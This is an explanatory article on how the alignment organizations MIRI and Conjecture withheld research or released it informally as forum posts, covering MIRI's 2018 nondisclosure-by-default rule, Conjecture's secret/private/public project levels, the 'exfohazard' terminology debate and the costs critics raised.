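# Alignment organizations that withheld research or kept it in forum posts: MIRI, Conjecture and the dispute over publishing

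## What was withheld, what was posted informally, and by whom

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems, including ones more capable than people, pursue the goals their developers intend. Much of the field developed outside universities, in nonprofits, startups and online forums, and some of its organizations have treated academic papers as optional. The argument over whether that is wise centers on two of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its new results internal. Conjecture, a London company, adopted a similar rule in 2022 and released most of its public work as posts on a web forum.

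MIRI and Conjecture worried that their findings might help somebody build dangerous AI sooner, and MIRI also expected to work faster in private. Critics reply that outsiders cannot check, fund or build on research they never see.

### The two organizations

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, which is nearly the opposite of its present aim. They assumed that greater intelligence would come with greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, according to a strategy update (MIRI, 2024). MIRI is a tax-exempt charity that depends on donors. It has never been one of the major organizations, and Anna Salamon, a board member, remarked in 2018 that many "larger and richer" ones were by then talking about AI safety.

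From 2013 MIRI's main research was agent foundations, a mathematical program on reasoning, decision and agency. In 2017 it added a second, engineering-heavy program, and this is the main body of work it withheld. In 2018 MIRI described the program in outline but kept the technical details private. Its staff were building software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. They were looking for a new basis for AI to replace gradient descent, which trains neural networks through repeated small corrections. They wanted systems whose workings people could understand from the start, and did not expect to beat existing methods on speed or cost.

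Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour announced Conjecture on 8 April 2022 as a for-profit company backed by venture capital. Its launch post (Conjecture, 2022) listed Nat Friedman, Patrick and John Collison, Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried among its backers. The founders kept complete control, and they argued that having products on the market would let them raise money quickly for alignment work. Conjecture received roughly $10 million in 2022 and grew from four employees to at least 22 within about two years. Its first agenda was mostly about how to think about what a large language model is doing when it writes, and how to interpret the internal workings of models with billions of parameters.

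Leahy and Black had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, a research collective that built language models and gave them away. Its GPT-J-6B was the largest open model of its type in the world when it was released in June 2021, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*. EleutherAI released a larger one in February 2022, and two months later Leahy and Black were running Conjecture, which disclosed nothing by default.

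### From secret to peer reviewed

A *research agenda* sets out the problems a group plans to work on and why they matter; it need not contain any results. A *preprint* is a paper that its authors put online before peer review, or without ever seeking it. Computer scientists usually use arXiv, a free server whose moderators screen submissions but do not vouch for their correctness. Before publishing a *peer-reviewed paper*, a journal or conference sends it to specialists, who can ask for changes or reject it. An *Alignment Forum post* is an article on a public website where alignment researchers publish and comment on one another's work. It also appears on LessWrong, a larger discussion site. Any checking is done by readers in the comments after publication.

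These make up the upper part of a ladder of disclosure:

1. **Secret within the organization.** Only certain colleagues know. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, from July 2022, reserved "secret" projects for selected individuals and "private" ones for selected groups.
2. **Shared with chosen outsiders.** MIRI named other closed safety groups as possible recipients, along with groups strongly committed to security and the common good.
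3. **Posted on a forum.** Anyone can read the work. Conjecture chose the Alignment Forum as its main outlet.
4. **Put on arXiv.** The work now has the form of a paper, and academics can find and cite it in the usual way. MIRI did this with its best-known result in 2016.
5. **Peer reviewed.** Specialists have judged the work before publication. MIRI had a few papers of this kind.

Withholding a result and posting it informally are separate decisions. When a group moves a result from chosen outsiders to a public forum, anyone can read it, including AI companies, so the main reason to hesitate is danger. Turning a forum post into a preprint or a reviewed paper takes more work and changes who checks it, and the reasons to hesitate are mostly time, audience and fit. A group could withhold half its work and write careful papers about the rest, or it could withhold nothing and never write a paper.

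Withholding research and posting it informally are easy to confuse because the same people often decided to do both. Conjecture, for example, named the Alignment Forum as its main outlet in its launch post, and in the next sentence promised an internal review of everything it shared.

### "Infohazard" and "exfohazard"

Both sides call dangerous knowledge an "information hazard", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined it as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of "true information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He expressly left open how common such harms are and how they compare with the benefits of free information, so the paper does not settle whether secrecy is justified.

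Three of his categories matter here. A *data hazard* comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* can come from a general idea without any details, since the idea of using fission for a bomb may be all a capable developer needs. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to a potent idea that is already public.

MIRI feared idea hazards. Its researchers wanted clearer concepts of what optimization is and how to aim it, and they thought the same concepts might suggest new ways of building powerful systems. A group worried about attention hazards might also prefer a post to a paper partly for safety. Both are equally public, but a polished paper that circulates widely may do more to put an idea in front of people who can use it. Choosing a post seems to offer little protection, though, and Bostrom warned that an adversary who notices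 an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable.

By 2022 the short form "infohazard" had two meanings, and Yudkowsky objected to one of them in *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info* (2022). This was information that does not hurt the person who knows it but that society would prefer nobody knew. His example was a cheap way of making nuclear weapons from household materials, which the person who knew it could even sell. He wanted to keep "infohazard" for the stranger case of information the hearer would rather not be told, such as a spoiler for a half-read novel. He thought the word had picked up mystical overtones from that use that did not belong in a discussion of ordinary dangerous secrets. A reader with the handle shminux proposed "outfohazard" for the collective kind. Yudkowsky's mind kept turning it into "exfohazard", and he settled on that.

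One commenter objected that people in biodefense do use "infohazard" in Bostrom's broad sense and should be able to keep the word. She had earlier proposed "cognitohazard" for information that harms the knower, without success. Two weeks after Yudkowsky's post, Conjecture called "infohazard" underspecified and spelled out both meanings. It still used the word for information that speeds up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, although "exfohazard" would have been the exact term. "Exfohazard" has survived as a minority usage. LessWrong's index page for the subject, *Information Hazards*, lists three later posts with some form of the word in their titles.

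### Commercial secrecy is something else

Companies also keep secrets to stop rivals from learning what they know and weakening their competitive position, a risk Bostrom classed separately as the *intellectual property hazard*. They guard against it with patents, non-disclosure agreements and pay schemes that discourage staff from leaving. A leak of commercial secrets hurts the firm but may well benefit its rivals and customers, whereas MIRI and Conjecture were worried about leaks that would hurt everyone, including the organization that leaked. The two motives can look identical from outside, especially in the case of Conjecture, which had investors and planned to sell products. A rule against spreading capability insights would have suited an ordinary startup just as well. MIRI had nothing to sell. It did compare its policy to the "stealth mode" of startup founders, but the similarity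 it had in mind was freedom from distraction.

### How MIRI published before 2017

In the years after 2013, before it began withholding research, MIRI published openly to help get the wider alignment field off to a good start. In 2014 it published its first research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. It followed this with technical work on topics including corrigibility (how to build an AI that does not resist correction), decision theory, and how a system can reason reliably about itself. Researchers also posted half-finished ideas. At a MIRI workshop in May 2015, the organizers set aside time for writing blog posts, and writing such posts was a large part of how the mathematician Scott Garrabrant kept himself motivated.

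Few of these results went through peer review, and those that did were easy to overlook. In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of several MIRI papers. One reviewer was unsure whether to credit a paper with an idea called model polymorphism, and said the idea had not appeared in peer-reviewed work. In fact, as a note in the same document points out, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares had presented it at a peer-reviewed conference in 2014.

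*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, September 2016) presented the result that tested MIRI's habits. It gives a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, including ones that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and for improving those probabilities with more computation time. Each probability works like the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The method guarantees that no trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy and takes limited risk can make unlimited profits against those prices.

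Garrabrant had the central idea seven months earlier. He had been working on two problems: assigning sensible odds to statements whose truth looks random to any quick computation, and making the probabilities converge to a consistent set. While walking to work in February 2016, he noticed that one betting condition covered both. He and his colleague Jessica Taylor proved the core of the result that day.

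A story later circulated on the forums that MIRI then spent almost six months deciding whether to disclose it. According to Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, the team spent those months cleaning up the theory, and for "much of this time" its members were still unsure whether they wanted to make it public. The work would have taken months anyway, and nothing in his account suggests that their hesitation caused the delay.

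In a passage that MIRI quoted in 2018, Salamon recalled that the institute had "tried paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it, even though it contained only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. She added that MIRI had done something similar with timeless decision theory, an older account of rational choice. MIRI was therefore already used to vetting single results by 2018. The new rule changed the default, so that a result stayed internal unless somebody made a case for releasing it.

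After releasing its logical induction result, MIRI sought to publish it formally. Asked on a forum whether the result would be published or presented at a conference, MIRI answered that the paper was on its way to journals and that it definitely planned to publish more in leading venues. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a further paper on the same criterion by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, came out in July 2017. Little more than a year later, MIRI adopted a rule that most of its results would stay internal.

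### Main events, 2014 to 2026

- **2014:** MIRI publishes its agent foundations agenda.
- **February 2016:** Garrabrant finds the central idea of logical induction.
- **September 2016:** MIRI releases the logical induction paper.
- **2017:** MIRI begins its engineering-heavy research directions.
- **2018:** MIRI makes its research nondisclosed-by-default.
- **December 2020:** MIRI reports that the 2017 research push has "largely failed".
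- **8 April 2022:** Conjecture launches, with non-disclosure by default and the Alignment Forum as its main outlet.
- **15 July 2022:** Yudkowsky objects to the broad use of "infohazard"; "exfohazard" comes out of the discussion.
- **29 July 2022:** Conjecture publishes its *Internal Infohazard Policy*.
- **2023:** MIRI shifts its strategy toward policy and public communication, ahead of research.
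- **December 2024:** Conjecture publishes a roadmap for what it calls "cognitive software".
- **March 2026:** Leahy announces that Conjecture is drawing to a close and joins the nonprofit ControlAI, as Wikipedia records.

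## MIRI's case for keeping research internal by default

MIRI began withholding some of its research more than a year before it announced a rule. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), staff told supporters that some new, exploratory work would stay private "at least through late 2017", and that they would reconsider in the fall. They reasoned that publishing might slightly shorten the time until AGI, and that researchers would have more attention to spare if they did not have to weigh the safety of each new result. By the following spring, outsiders could no longer follow all of the institute's progress. In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Garrabrant graded each research area from 1 to 5 but left out work that MIRI did not expect to release soon.

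On 22 November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep its research internal by default. Nate Soares, then executive director, wrote the announcement, though he noted that colleagues had written parts of it. He said he was trying to convey what he believed, "but not necessarily why", and he did not claim that any rational person in his position would choose the same policy.

### The rule

Under the rule, "most results discovered within MIRI will remain internal-only" unless somebody makes "an explicit decision to release" them, usually because of "a specific anticipated safety upside". A researcher who wanted to publish a result would therefore normally have to name some good that publication would do, not just show that the result was harmless.

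The words "most" and "usually" left room for exceptions, and MIRI continued to publish some work. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced the policy alongside several new public posts on decision theory and related problems. Even so, the policy broke sharply with the openness customary in computer science. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), MIRI was the first AI research group to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the step seemed useful, if only because it would generate data about the consequences.

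Soares gave five reasons. MIRI was in a hurry, its half-formed ideas were of little use to others, and its researchers would get further if they could concentrate. They would also think more freely if they did not worry that their ideas might help someone build dangerous AI. Finally, they would have to judge that danger only when someone proposed a public release, rather than before talking to a colleague.

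### Deconfusion

These reasons depend on what MIRI thought it was producing. Soares called it deconfusion, which he explained as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example of infinity, saying that at ten he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides of the equation. He thought the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he could think clearly about the subject because he had learned the better concepts that later mathematicians had worked out.

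Soares thought people working on AI alignment were still at the confused stage. They talk about "aiming" an "optimization" process at a goal, and he admitted that he could not define either word without some risk of talking nonsense. He gave the example of programs that play chess or Go. Nobody expects them to take over the world, partly because they reason only about a board. But it is hard to say what reasoning about the world consists of. A hunter-gatherer who believes the forest is full of spirits is somehow doing it and a chess program is not, but Soares could not state the difference.

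A successful piece of deconfusion might therefore be only a definition or a better question. He saw logical induction this way. He was excited that there was now a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, when a few years earlier nobody could write one down even in principle. He did not care much about the particular algorithm.

MIRI used the history of physics to explain why such work might look unimpressive for years. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electromagnetic phenomena, guided by an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later read Faraday's work and condensed it into a few equations. Soares compared MIRI to Faraday, describing most of its current research as "a form of rambling" that practical scientists could reasonably skip while they waited for the equivalent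 of Maxwell's equations. He also concluded from this history that such advances tend to come from small groups and spread quickly once the concepts are coherent.

The comparison is awkward for a policy of withholding, though, because Maxwell did not work in Faraday's laboratory and could find the equations because Faraday had published his observations. If MIRI's notes stayed internal, anyone who did for them what Maxwell did for Faraday's observations would have to be on the staff already, or among the few outsiders MIRI chose to tell. Soares seems to have expected MIRI to do its own distilling, which is possible, although in Faraday's case someone else did it.

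### Haste and the cost of explaining

Soares thought AGI was likely to cause a catastrophe and did not know how long humanity had. He also suspected that the work had to happen in sequence, because some confusions could not be resolved until others had been. If so, adding people later cannot fully make up for lost time, and every month a key researcher spends explaining the work delays the next step.

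MIRI (2016) reported that its staff had spent large portions of the first half of that year writing up existing results and proposals and coordinating with other researchers. Later that year, in *MIRI update and fundraising case*, the institute named technical writing as one of its main bottlenecks. Impatience with writing is still common among people who expect AGI soon. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, described their attitude as "We can't be standing around writing."

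MIRI's staff knew, however, that writing is also part of doing research. A footnote to the 2017 strategy update said that the time writing took would "often be smaller than the benefits of the writing process and resultant papers". Soares conceded something similar in 2018, when he said that the logical induction paper's authors had become less confused while writing it. He did not explain why the balance had shifted in a year and a half. Perhaps he was thinking of ideas at an earlier stage, which take longer to explain and give the reader less.

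He doubted that readers gained much. Machine learning researchers were not using logical induction, and he had never expected them to. He repeatedly met people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood their purpose. If the same confusions had bothered the rest of the field as much as they bothered him, he said, keeping quiet would have felt like a much greater loss.

This may be true of working machine learning researchers, but they were not MIRI's only readers. In a comment on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a LessWrong post that linked to the announcement, Donald Hobson pointed out that the analysis left out new trainees. He wrote that someone who might join MIRI in five years was probably already reading its existing work to find out whether they were capable of it, and would arrive having thought along the right lines for years. Hobson accepted that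 MIRI should hold ideas back until it was confident they were safe, but added that if a formal paper then took too much time, "any rough scraps will still be read by the dedicated".

### Focus

Soares did not consider focus a major reason on its own. He observed that early-stage science has often come from solitary or isolated people, perhaps because they can slowly develop a new way of dividing up a subject without constantly translating it into everyone else's terms. He also thought that researchers underestimate how much effort they spend imagining what others will think of their work. He said they notice it only when they spend a long stretch in a closed room and have promised themselves that nothing said there will get out.

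Ben Pace, who works on LessWrong, found this convincing. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who worked alone from 1945 to 1948 and credited those years with teaching him to follow his own sense of what was worth understanding, regardless of fashion. Grothendieck's example shows the value of working alone for a while, but he later published an enormous amount, so it offers little support for keeping the results private as well.

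### Freedom to think, and the closed rooms

Pace was more surprised by an argument about how caution affects a researcher's own thinking, which Soares described roughly as follows. A researcher at MIRI knows that an insight about alignment could, years later, help somebody build a more powerful AI. Working out whether an idea carries this risk takes a lot of effort, and nobody has done that work when the idea is just beginning to form, so the researcher flinches away from having it at all. Soares counted himself among those who did this, and he thought the ideas they were avoiding might include most of the deep ones. Researchers who work in public in effect look only for ideas that are fine to share with everybody, which excludes everything that is "only probably safe".

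The new rule was meant to remove researchers' hesitation by postponing the safety check. When colleagues may repeat or publish what they hear, a cautious person has to consider whether an idea is dangerous before sharing it with them. Keeping everything internal by default lets that person talk freely and leave the question until somebody wants to release the idea. Soares thought this was an improvement even when the worry turned out to be "paranoid or silly".

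His evidence came from trials in which MIRI set up closed research retreats and closed rooms. Everyone there knew, and knew that the others knew, that no idea would leave "except perhaps after some lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everybody's active support. Participants reported that they could think more freely and that their brainstorming sessions went further and wider.

This is weak evidence for a policy covering most of an institute's work. Soares did not say how many retreats there were, how many people attended or what ideas came out of them, and he did not compare them with open retreats of the same length. A few days away with good colleagues and no other duties might have felt just as liberating if the notes had gone online afterwards. The participants also worked somewhere that already took secrecy seriously, and they may have expected it to help.

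Still, people can usually tell whether they feel inhibited, and others recognized the problem. A commenter, Davidmanheim, said it very much resonated with him because people in biosecurity avoid talking publicly about how to prevent certain threats in case they give bad actors ideas. He wrote that having to separate what you think about from what you discuss "imposes a real cost". So it is quite believable that researchers felt freer working in private, but the reports offer little evidence about whether this led to better research.

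Some firmer evidence comes from factory work. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) used a field experiment and observers working among the staff to study the world's second-largest mobile phone factory, in China. He found that more privacy can improve workers' performance under certain conditions. Bernstein had measurable output, which MIRI did not. But assembling phones is not much like doing mathematics, and the factory did not keep its phones secret.

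Soares attributed the inhibition partly to the "conservative security mindset" that MIRI encouraged in its staff, who treated many insights as potentially dangerous until somebody had proved them harmless. Keeping research internal would do much less for a group without that worry. If the worry was mistaken, MIRI could have got some of the same benefit by persuading its researchers to worry less.

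### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares used two examples from mathematics to explain why they should not simply relax. Each represents a way a successful theory of alignment could turn out.

Interval arithmetic is a method for keeping track of errors. Computers store most numbers only approximately, and small errors can grow during a calculation. An ordinary square-root function takes and returns a single number, while the interval version takes and returns a lower and an upper bound. If the true value lies between 3.96 and 4.04, for example, the answer is a range from about 1.99 to 2.01, so the user knows how wrong the result could be. Working out how to do this took careful thought, but it doesn't make any calculation faster, so discovering it carries no risk of speeding up the matrix multiplications that neural networks depend on. Soares wrote that if alignment theory is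 like this, MIRI should spread it as widely as possible so that the people building powerful AI adopt it.

Probability theory and statistics, by contrast, were central to how researchers arrived at machine learning, and researchers still use both to think about their algorithms. This is true even though probability theory alone cannot identify pictures of cats, and a programmer can build a system that does so while hardly thinking about probability. No reader of an early treatise on games of chance could have predicted that the theory would contribute to machine learning. A theory of how to aim an optimizer might likewise suggest how to build a stronger one, and then it is much less clear that MIRI would do good by publishing it.

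Soares did not claim to know which of these was closer to the truth. He found it "quite plausible" that the concepts MIRI was looking for would also make AI more powerful, and very hard to predict what an insight might lead to five or ten years later. He concluded that MIRI should be slow to release its research, with "potentially very long delays".

Uncertainty alone does not justify that conclusion, because if the theory resembles interval arithmetic, each year of delay is a year in which developers build systems without it. Delay is the better choice only if wrongly releasing a result is worse than wrongly withholding it. MIRI argued that it is, because staff who withhold a result can decide later whether to develop it and whom to tell, but they cannot take back a published one. Soares acknowledged that waiting has drawbacks too. Other people have less time to build on the result, and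 someone may find it independently in the meantime, duplicating the work. He did not try to estimate either risk.

His view that MIRI's ideas were useless to practicing researchers is compatible with the danger argument if the danger takes time to develop. An idea nobody can apply today might become powerful once somebody has distilled it. But in that case the distilled version is the one to be careful with, and rough notes are a problem mainly if an outsider might distill them before MIRI does.

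### If powerful AI is near

Other people have to build on an abstract insight for years before it makes an AI system more capable. Soares therefore thought the danger of advancing capabilities mattered less if AGI was close. If deep learning was already on the brink of AGI in 2018, MIRI's concepts had little time to influence capabilities research, and most of their impact would come from applying them directly to deep-learning systems.

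Many of his colleagues considered this at least plausible. In MIRI's 2017 update, research staff on average gave a moderately higher probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier, but they still saw a medium-to-high probability that it would not arrive by then. They disagreed among themselves, and Soares was not comfortable with a policy that was "safe only in worlds where timelines are short".

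That is a sensible hedge, but it means the reason for the policy depends on how far away AGI is. If AGI is far away, MIRI's secrecy might prevent real harm. If it is close, secrecy mostly saves time, and there is little reason to withhold any result that helps align the systems companies are building, because other groups would need it quickly. MIRI was mainly looking for an alternative to those systems, so it may not have expected many such results.

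### Research closure in the "Six Dimensions"

MIRI's leaders also thought a safe AGI project would need secrecy. In November 2017, Yudkowsky wrote a reply to an AI researcher who had asked him to list the qualities of a good project, and MIRI published it in 2022 as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. He asked for trustworthy leadership, strong security, a commitment to the common good, a deep understanding of alignment, and enough resources to stay ahead of less careful rivals. He also asked for "research closure", meaning that the project could confine its intellectual property to a trustworthy section and "prevent its release by sheer default".

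Yudkowsky described several levels of closure. At the lowest, which he called "token", a researcher can get away with not publishing a discovery that would obviously make AI more powerful, but somebody always objects that another group will publish a similar idea in six months. At the next level, some staff work in a closed silo with the leadership's approval, and the others accept that this is not "a trick to get out of needing to write papers". He considered closure adequate only when everybody on the project agreed with it and the project shared information only with those who needed it.

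He was this strict because he expected the leading project to spend at least a year with an AGI that it could not yet safely use to stop others from destroying the world. During that year, anyone who obtained the code could remove the safeguards, run the AGI at full power and destroy the world themselves. He thought leaked ideas could also be disastrous, because a rival with the key ideas and lessons from a careful project might build an unaligned AGI with a tenth of the labor.

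MIRI had no AGI that could leak. A 2017 strategy statement, which a staff member quoted in the comments on Yudkowsky's document, described MIRI's role as working out which approaches to AGI would be possible to align and sharing what it learned with leading developers. Yudkowsky's forecast therefore does not justify keeping an institute's early theory secret, unless the theory might turn out like probability theory, but it does make the 2018 rule easier to understand. Yudkowsky thought that if a tightly closed project merged with a looser one, the result would be only as closed as the looser one. People who believed this and hoped to work with a careful AGI project one day had some reason to make secrecy a habit early, though Soares did not make this argument.

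### The costs, and why 2018

Soares expected substantial costs and listed five:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's insights.
- MIRI would get less scientific feedback from visitors and outside researchers.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money.
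- Secrecy itself would bring social costs and extra administration.

He expected some of these costs to be worse than others. MIRI would try to make up for the loss in recruiting through events such as its 4.5-day workshops for computer scientists and a summer program that had taken 30 fellows that year. He was not very worried about slowing down other researchers. The other three costs, he wrote, "will probably be paid in full". He still expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research significantly overall.

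Readers on LessWrong soon gave examples of what he meant. One, TurnTrout, was planning a dissertation on corrigibility and AI systems with limited impact. TurnTrout thought the policy might be beneficial but said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights that MIRI already had. Another, John Maxwell, noticed that MIRI used "optimization" to mean both finding the highest or lowest value of a function and an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences. He thought this was causing needless confusion. Clarifying muddled terms was MIRI's own aim, but Maxwell could help only with the work it had published.

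MIRI said these drawbacks had kept it from adopting the policy years earlier, but by 2018 it thought it could accept them. Soares said that persuading others had seemed like something MIRI was especially suited to do before a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, which brought AI researchers together with people worried about the technology. Now he believed that outreach made up a large majority of the research activity inspired by concern about AGI, and three other dedicated teams were working on technical alignment, at UC Berkeley, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Pace agreed that the policy made sense for an organization that cared only about research progress, but he called it "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building up the field.

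MIRI also had less trouble with funding. It had raised $2.29 million in 2016, up from $1.58 million the year before, and Soares reported further financial success since then. He still described funding as something of a bottleneck. MIRI opened its annual fundraiser four days after the announcement, so donors soon had to decide whether to pay for research they would not see.

### Which reasons call for secrecy

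MIRI could have posted its rough notes online every month, unedited, without writing papers or answering questions, and this would have taken very little time. If MIRI's only reasons for secrecy had been that it was in a hurry and that its half-formed ideas were not much use to others, posting the notes would have served it just as well, and Hobson's trainees could have read them. Some researchers might have found even a silent audience distracting, but MIRI could have avoided most of that problem by waiting a year before posting.

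The possibility of danger rules out the monthly notes. If an idea might help somebody build a more powerful AI, posting it without explanation does not make it safe. The wish to postpone the safety check is also a reason for privacy, but only until somebody has done the check. It does not explain why a result that passes should stay internal just because publishing it would have no specific safety benefit.

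A better argument for a lasting default comes from how the closed rooms worked. Pace pointed to the value of a long-term commitment to keeping research in a contained environment, rather than deciding case by case. If release were quick and easy, the people in the room would start wondering which of their ideas might get out, and would presumably begin to flinch again. The "irritating bureaucratic process" helped make the rooms feel closed. On this view, a strict default could be worthwhile even if nearly all the ideas were harmless. But the more readily MIRI released results that had passed the check, the less its researchers could count on privacy, and Soares did not discuss how to balance the two.

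MIRI also left some work unpublished without anyone suggesting that it was dangerous. In the 2018 post, Soares mentioned that he had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem from MIRI's 2014 agenda, which concerns how an AI system can trust the successors it builds. He wrote that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually", since he was not putting much time into papers. The "Six Dimensions" document went unpublished for more than four years. A staff member explained in the comments that some colleagues had long wanted to release it, but they had repeatedly failed to produce a revised version they were happy with. Outsiders could not tell unfinished write-ups like these from results that MIRI was withholding because it thought they were dangerous.

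## Conjecture's secrecy levels and its informal research output

Conjecture adopted a similar default of secrecy, although Connor Leahy had earlier worked to make language models public. In 2019, as a student, he trained an imitation of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the full version. He published his code and some smaller models that July. Others persuaded him to hold back the largest, which he released in November, a week after OpenAI released its own. In July 2020 he, Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI, at first to build an open copy of GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. A year later he was arguing that releasing large language models would help alignment research.

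### Why the founders moved away from openness

Most of Conjecture's founders and early staff had belonged to EleutherAI, according to the company's entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. When a reader asked about the apparent reversal from openness to secrecy, Leahy replied that the change was smaller than it looked. He wrote that EleutherAI had never had a rule of releasing everything and would not have released a model that surpassed the state of the art. But he added that a public, open-source community has few ways to contain a dangerous idea once a member has had it, and that EleutherAI had had trouble doing so.

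Leahy expected Conjecture to have such ideas often. He argued that lack of alignment is one of the main limits on how useful current models are, so even modest progress on alignment could make them more powerful. Since nobody can take back a published idea, he wanted time to think before each release. He said the aim was to make the spread of information "more intentional", not to make publication as hard as possible. Conjecture would likewise keep its models private by default and release some case by case.

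This is a more immediate worry than MIRI's. Conjecture was experimenting on large models, and a trick it found might help another company within weeks, not years. But if making models do what people want also makes them more valuable, this argument implies that almost all practical alignment research is hazardous to some degree, including the work Conjecture hoped other groups would share.

The founders also wanted an organization they could direct. In explaining its policy, Conjecture said the need for coordinated organizations was a major reason for starting a company "rather than just supplying EleutherAI with more compute".

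### Secret, private and public projects

In July 2022, Conjecture published its internal secrecy policy, leaving out the details of computer security. The policy applied to employees, interns and collaborators. It covered only information that could directly make AI more capable, not information that would merely embarrass the company if leaked.

Conjecture gave five examples of what it presumed to be dangerous. Three are obvious: code that trains neural networks faster, a new technique for doing so, and a theory that leads to such a technique. The other two concern published techniques. Staff were not to let outsiders know that Conjecture was using one to speed up training, or even that it was interested in one, because this would draw attention to the technique, which Bostrom would call an attention hazard.

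Every project at Conjecture was secret, private or public. A secret project had a written list of the people who knew about it, which could include outsiders and always included Leahy, the "infohazard coordinator". Everything related to the project was secret unless everyone on the list had agreed in writing to share it more widely. A private project could be shared with whole groups, such as Conjecture's staff or the staff of Conjecture and another alignment organization, but nobody could post about it on a forum or describe it in a paper. Conjecture told staff to use this level sparingly because the boundaries of a group are vague. Staff could tell anyone about a public project, though they were still supposed to use some discretion.

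Each secret or private project had an access document recording who knew about it and what they could discuss more freely. Conjecture preferred to apply the levels to whole projects or code repositories, because one secret is easier to track than a hundred. It accepted that this would hide some harmless material.

Staff could tell colleagues that they were working on something secret, but nothing more. Ideally, people who didn't need to know would not even learn how many secret projects existed. Anyone asked directly was to acknowledge the secrecy policy and explain the reasons for it.

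At the start of every project, Conjecture's researchers had to consider whether the work was dangerous, a question that MIRI's researchers could put off because they worked in private. They had to consider it again whenever they talked to a colleague who was not on the project's access list. Conjecture knew this policy had serious drawbacks. It wrote that 99% of ideas are "brain food", valuable only because people share them.

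### Who could move a project

When a project began, the coordinator and the project lead discussed what it covered, where information about it already existed, who knew about it and who should. Anyone could ask for it to be secret, and Leahy had to agree unless he could show that the matter was too complicated to accept immediately. Any new project that could conceivably lead to more capable AI was supposed to start out secret. Changing the level later required different people's consent depending on the direction:

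| Change | Who had to agree |
|---|---|
| Secret to private | Every member of the project, and the coordinator |
| Private to public | Every member of the project, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public to private | Staff were to avoid this |
| Public or private to secret | The coordinator, and in most cases the project lead |

A secret result therefore needed two rounds of approval before it could appear on a forum, and one reluctant member could block it in either round. Conjecture was still recruiting the trusted outsiders when it published the policy. It named the alignment researchers Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as examples of people it was considering.

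Adding a person to a secret was easier. A member proposed it to the project lead and then told the rest of the team, who could object. Leahy settled any disagreement. He could also veto a unanimous decision by the team, though he was supposed to do this only if he knew something its members did not.

### Leaks, dismissal and stress

Conjecture asked staff to sign non-disclosure agreements and said it would immediately dismiss anyone who broke the policy on purpose, including senior leaders. Leahy would decide whether a leak was intentional, and everyone who knew the secret could see how he reached his decision. If Leahy was the suspect, Gabriel Alfour would take over, and the company might bring in outside reviewers. It promised to be lenient about mistakes, especially in the first few months, so that people would report them quickly.

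Much of the accompanying advice is about ordinary life. Staff were to share secrets by word of mouth where possible, remember that Google Docs keeps deleted text in its version history, and avoid bragging to romantic partners. In one example scenario, an employee at an informal gathering meets someone who has a very good idea related to a secret project, and may never see that person again. The employee may not discuss the project but may find out how far the other person has got.

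Conjecture also expected secrecy to be lonely for its staff, whom it described as generally young and mostly immigrants. It said they did most of their socializing with coworkers and spent much of that time talking about projects. It thought the strain was to some extent appropriate, and that it should by default avoid hiring people who struggle to keep secrets. But it could not select people perfectly, and many people do not know in advance how they will cope with secrecy.

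Conjecture had a practical reason to care about isolation and stress among its staff, since both make a person more likely to reveal secrets. It said it would consider making sure no one worked only on secret projects, or adding a trusted friend to a project who would know its outline but not its technical details. Two staff members volunteered as confidants for anyone who would rather not go to the founders. Conjecture also wanted secrecy to carry no social penalty or prestige, so a junior engineer might know things that a senior one did not.

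### The leak calculation

Conjecture justified siloing, which means restricting information to named people even inside the company, with a short calculation. Suppose 30 people each keep all of the company's secrets with probability *p*. The chance that nobody leaks is *p* multiplied by itself 30 times:

- If *p* is 99%, the chance is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%.
- If *p* is 95%, it is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.
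- If *p* is 90%, it is 0.90³⁰, or about 4%.

Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company would leak. For a 90% chance of no leaks, each of the 30 people would need to be about 99.65% reliable.

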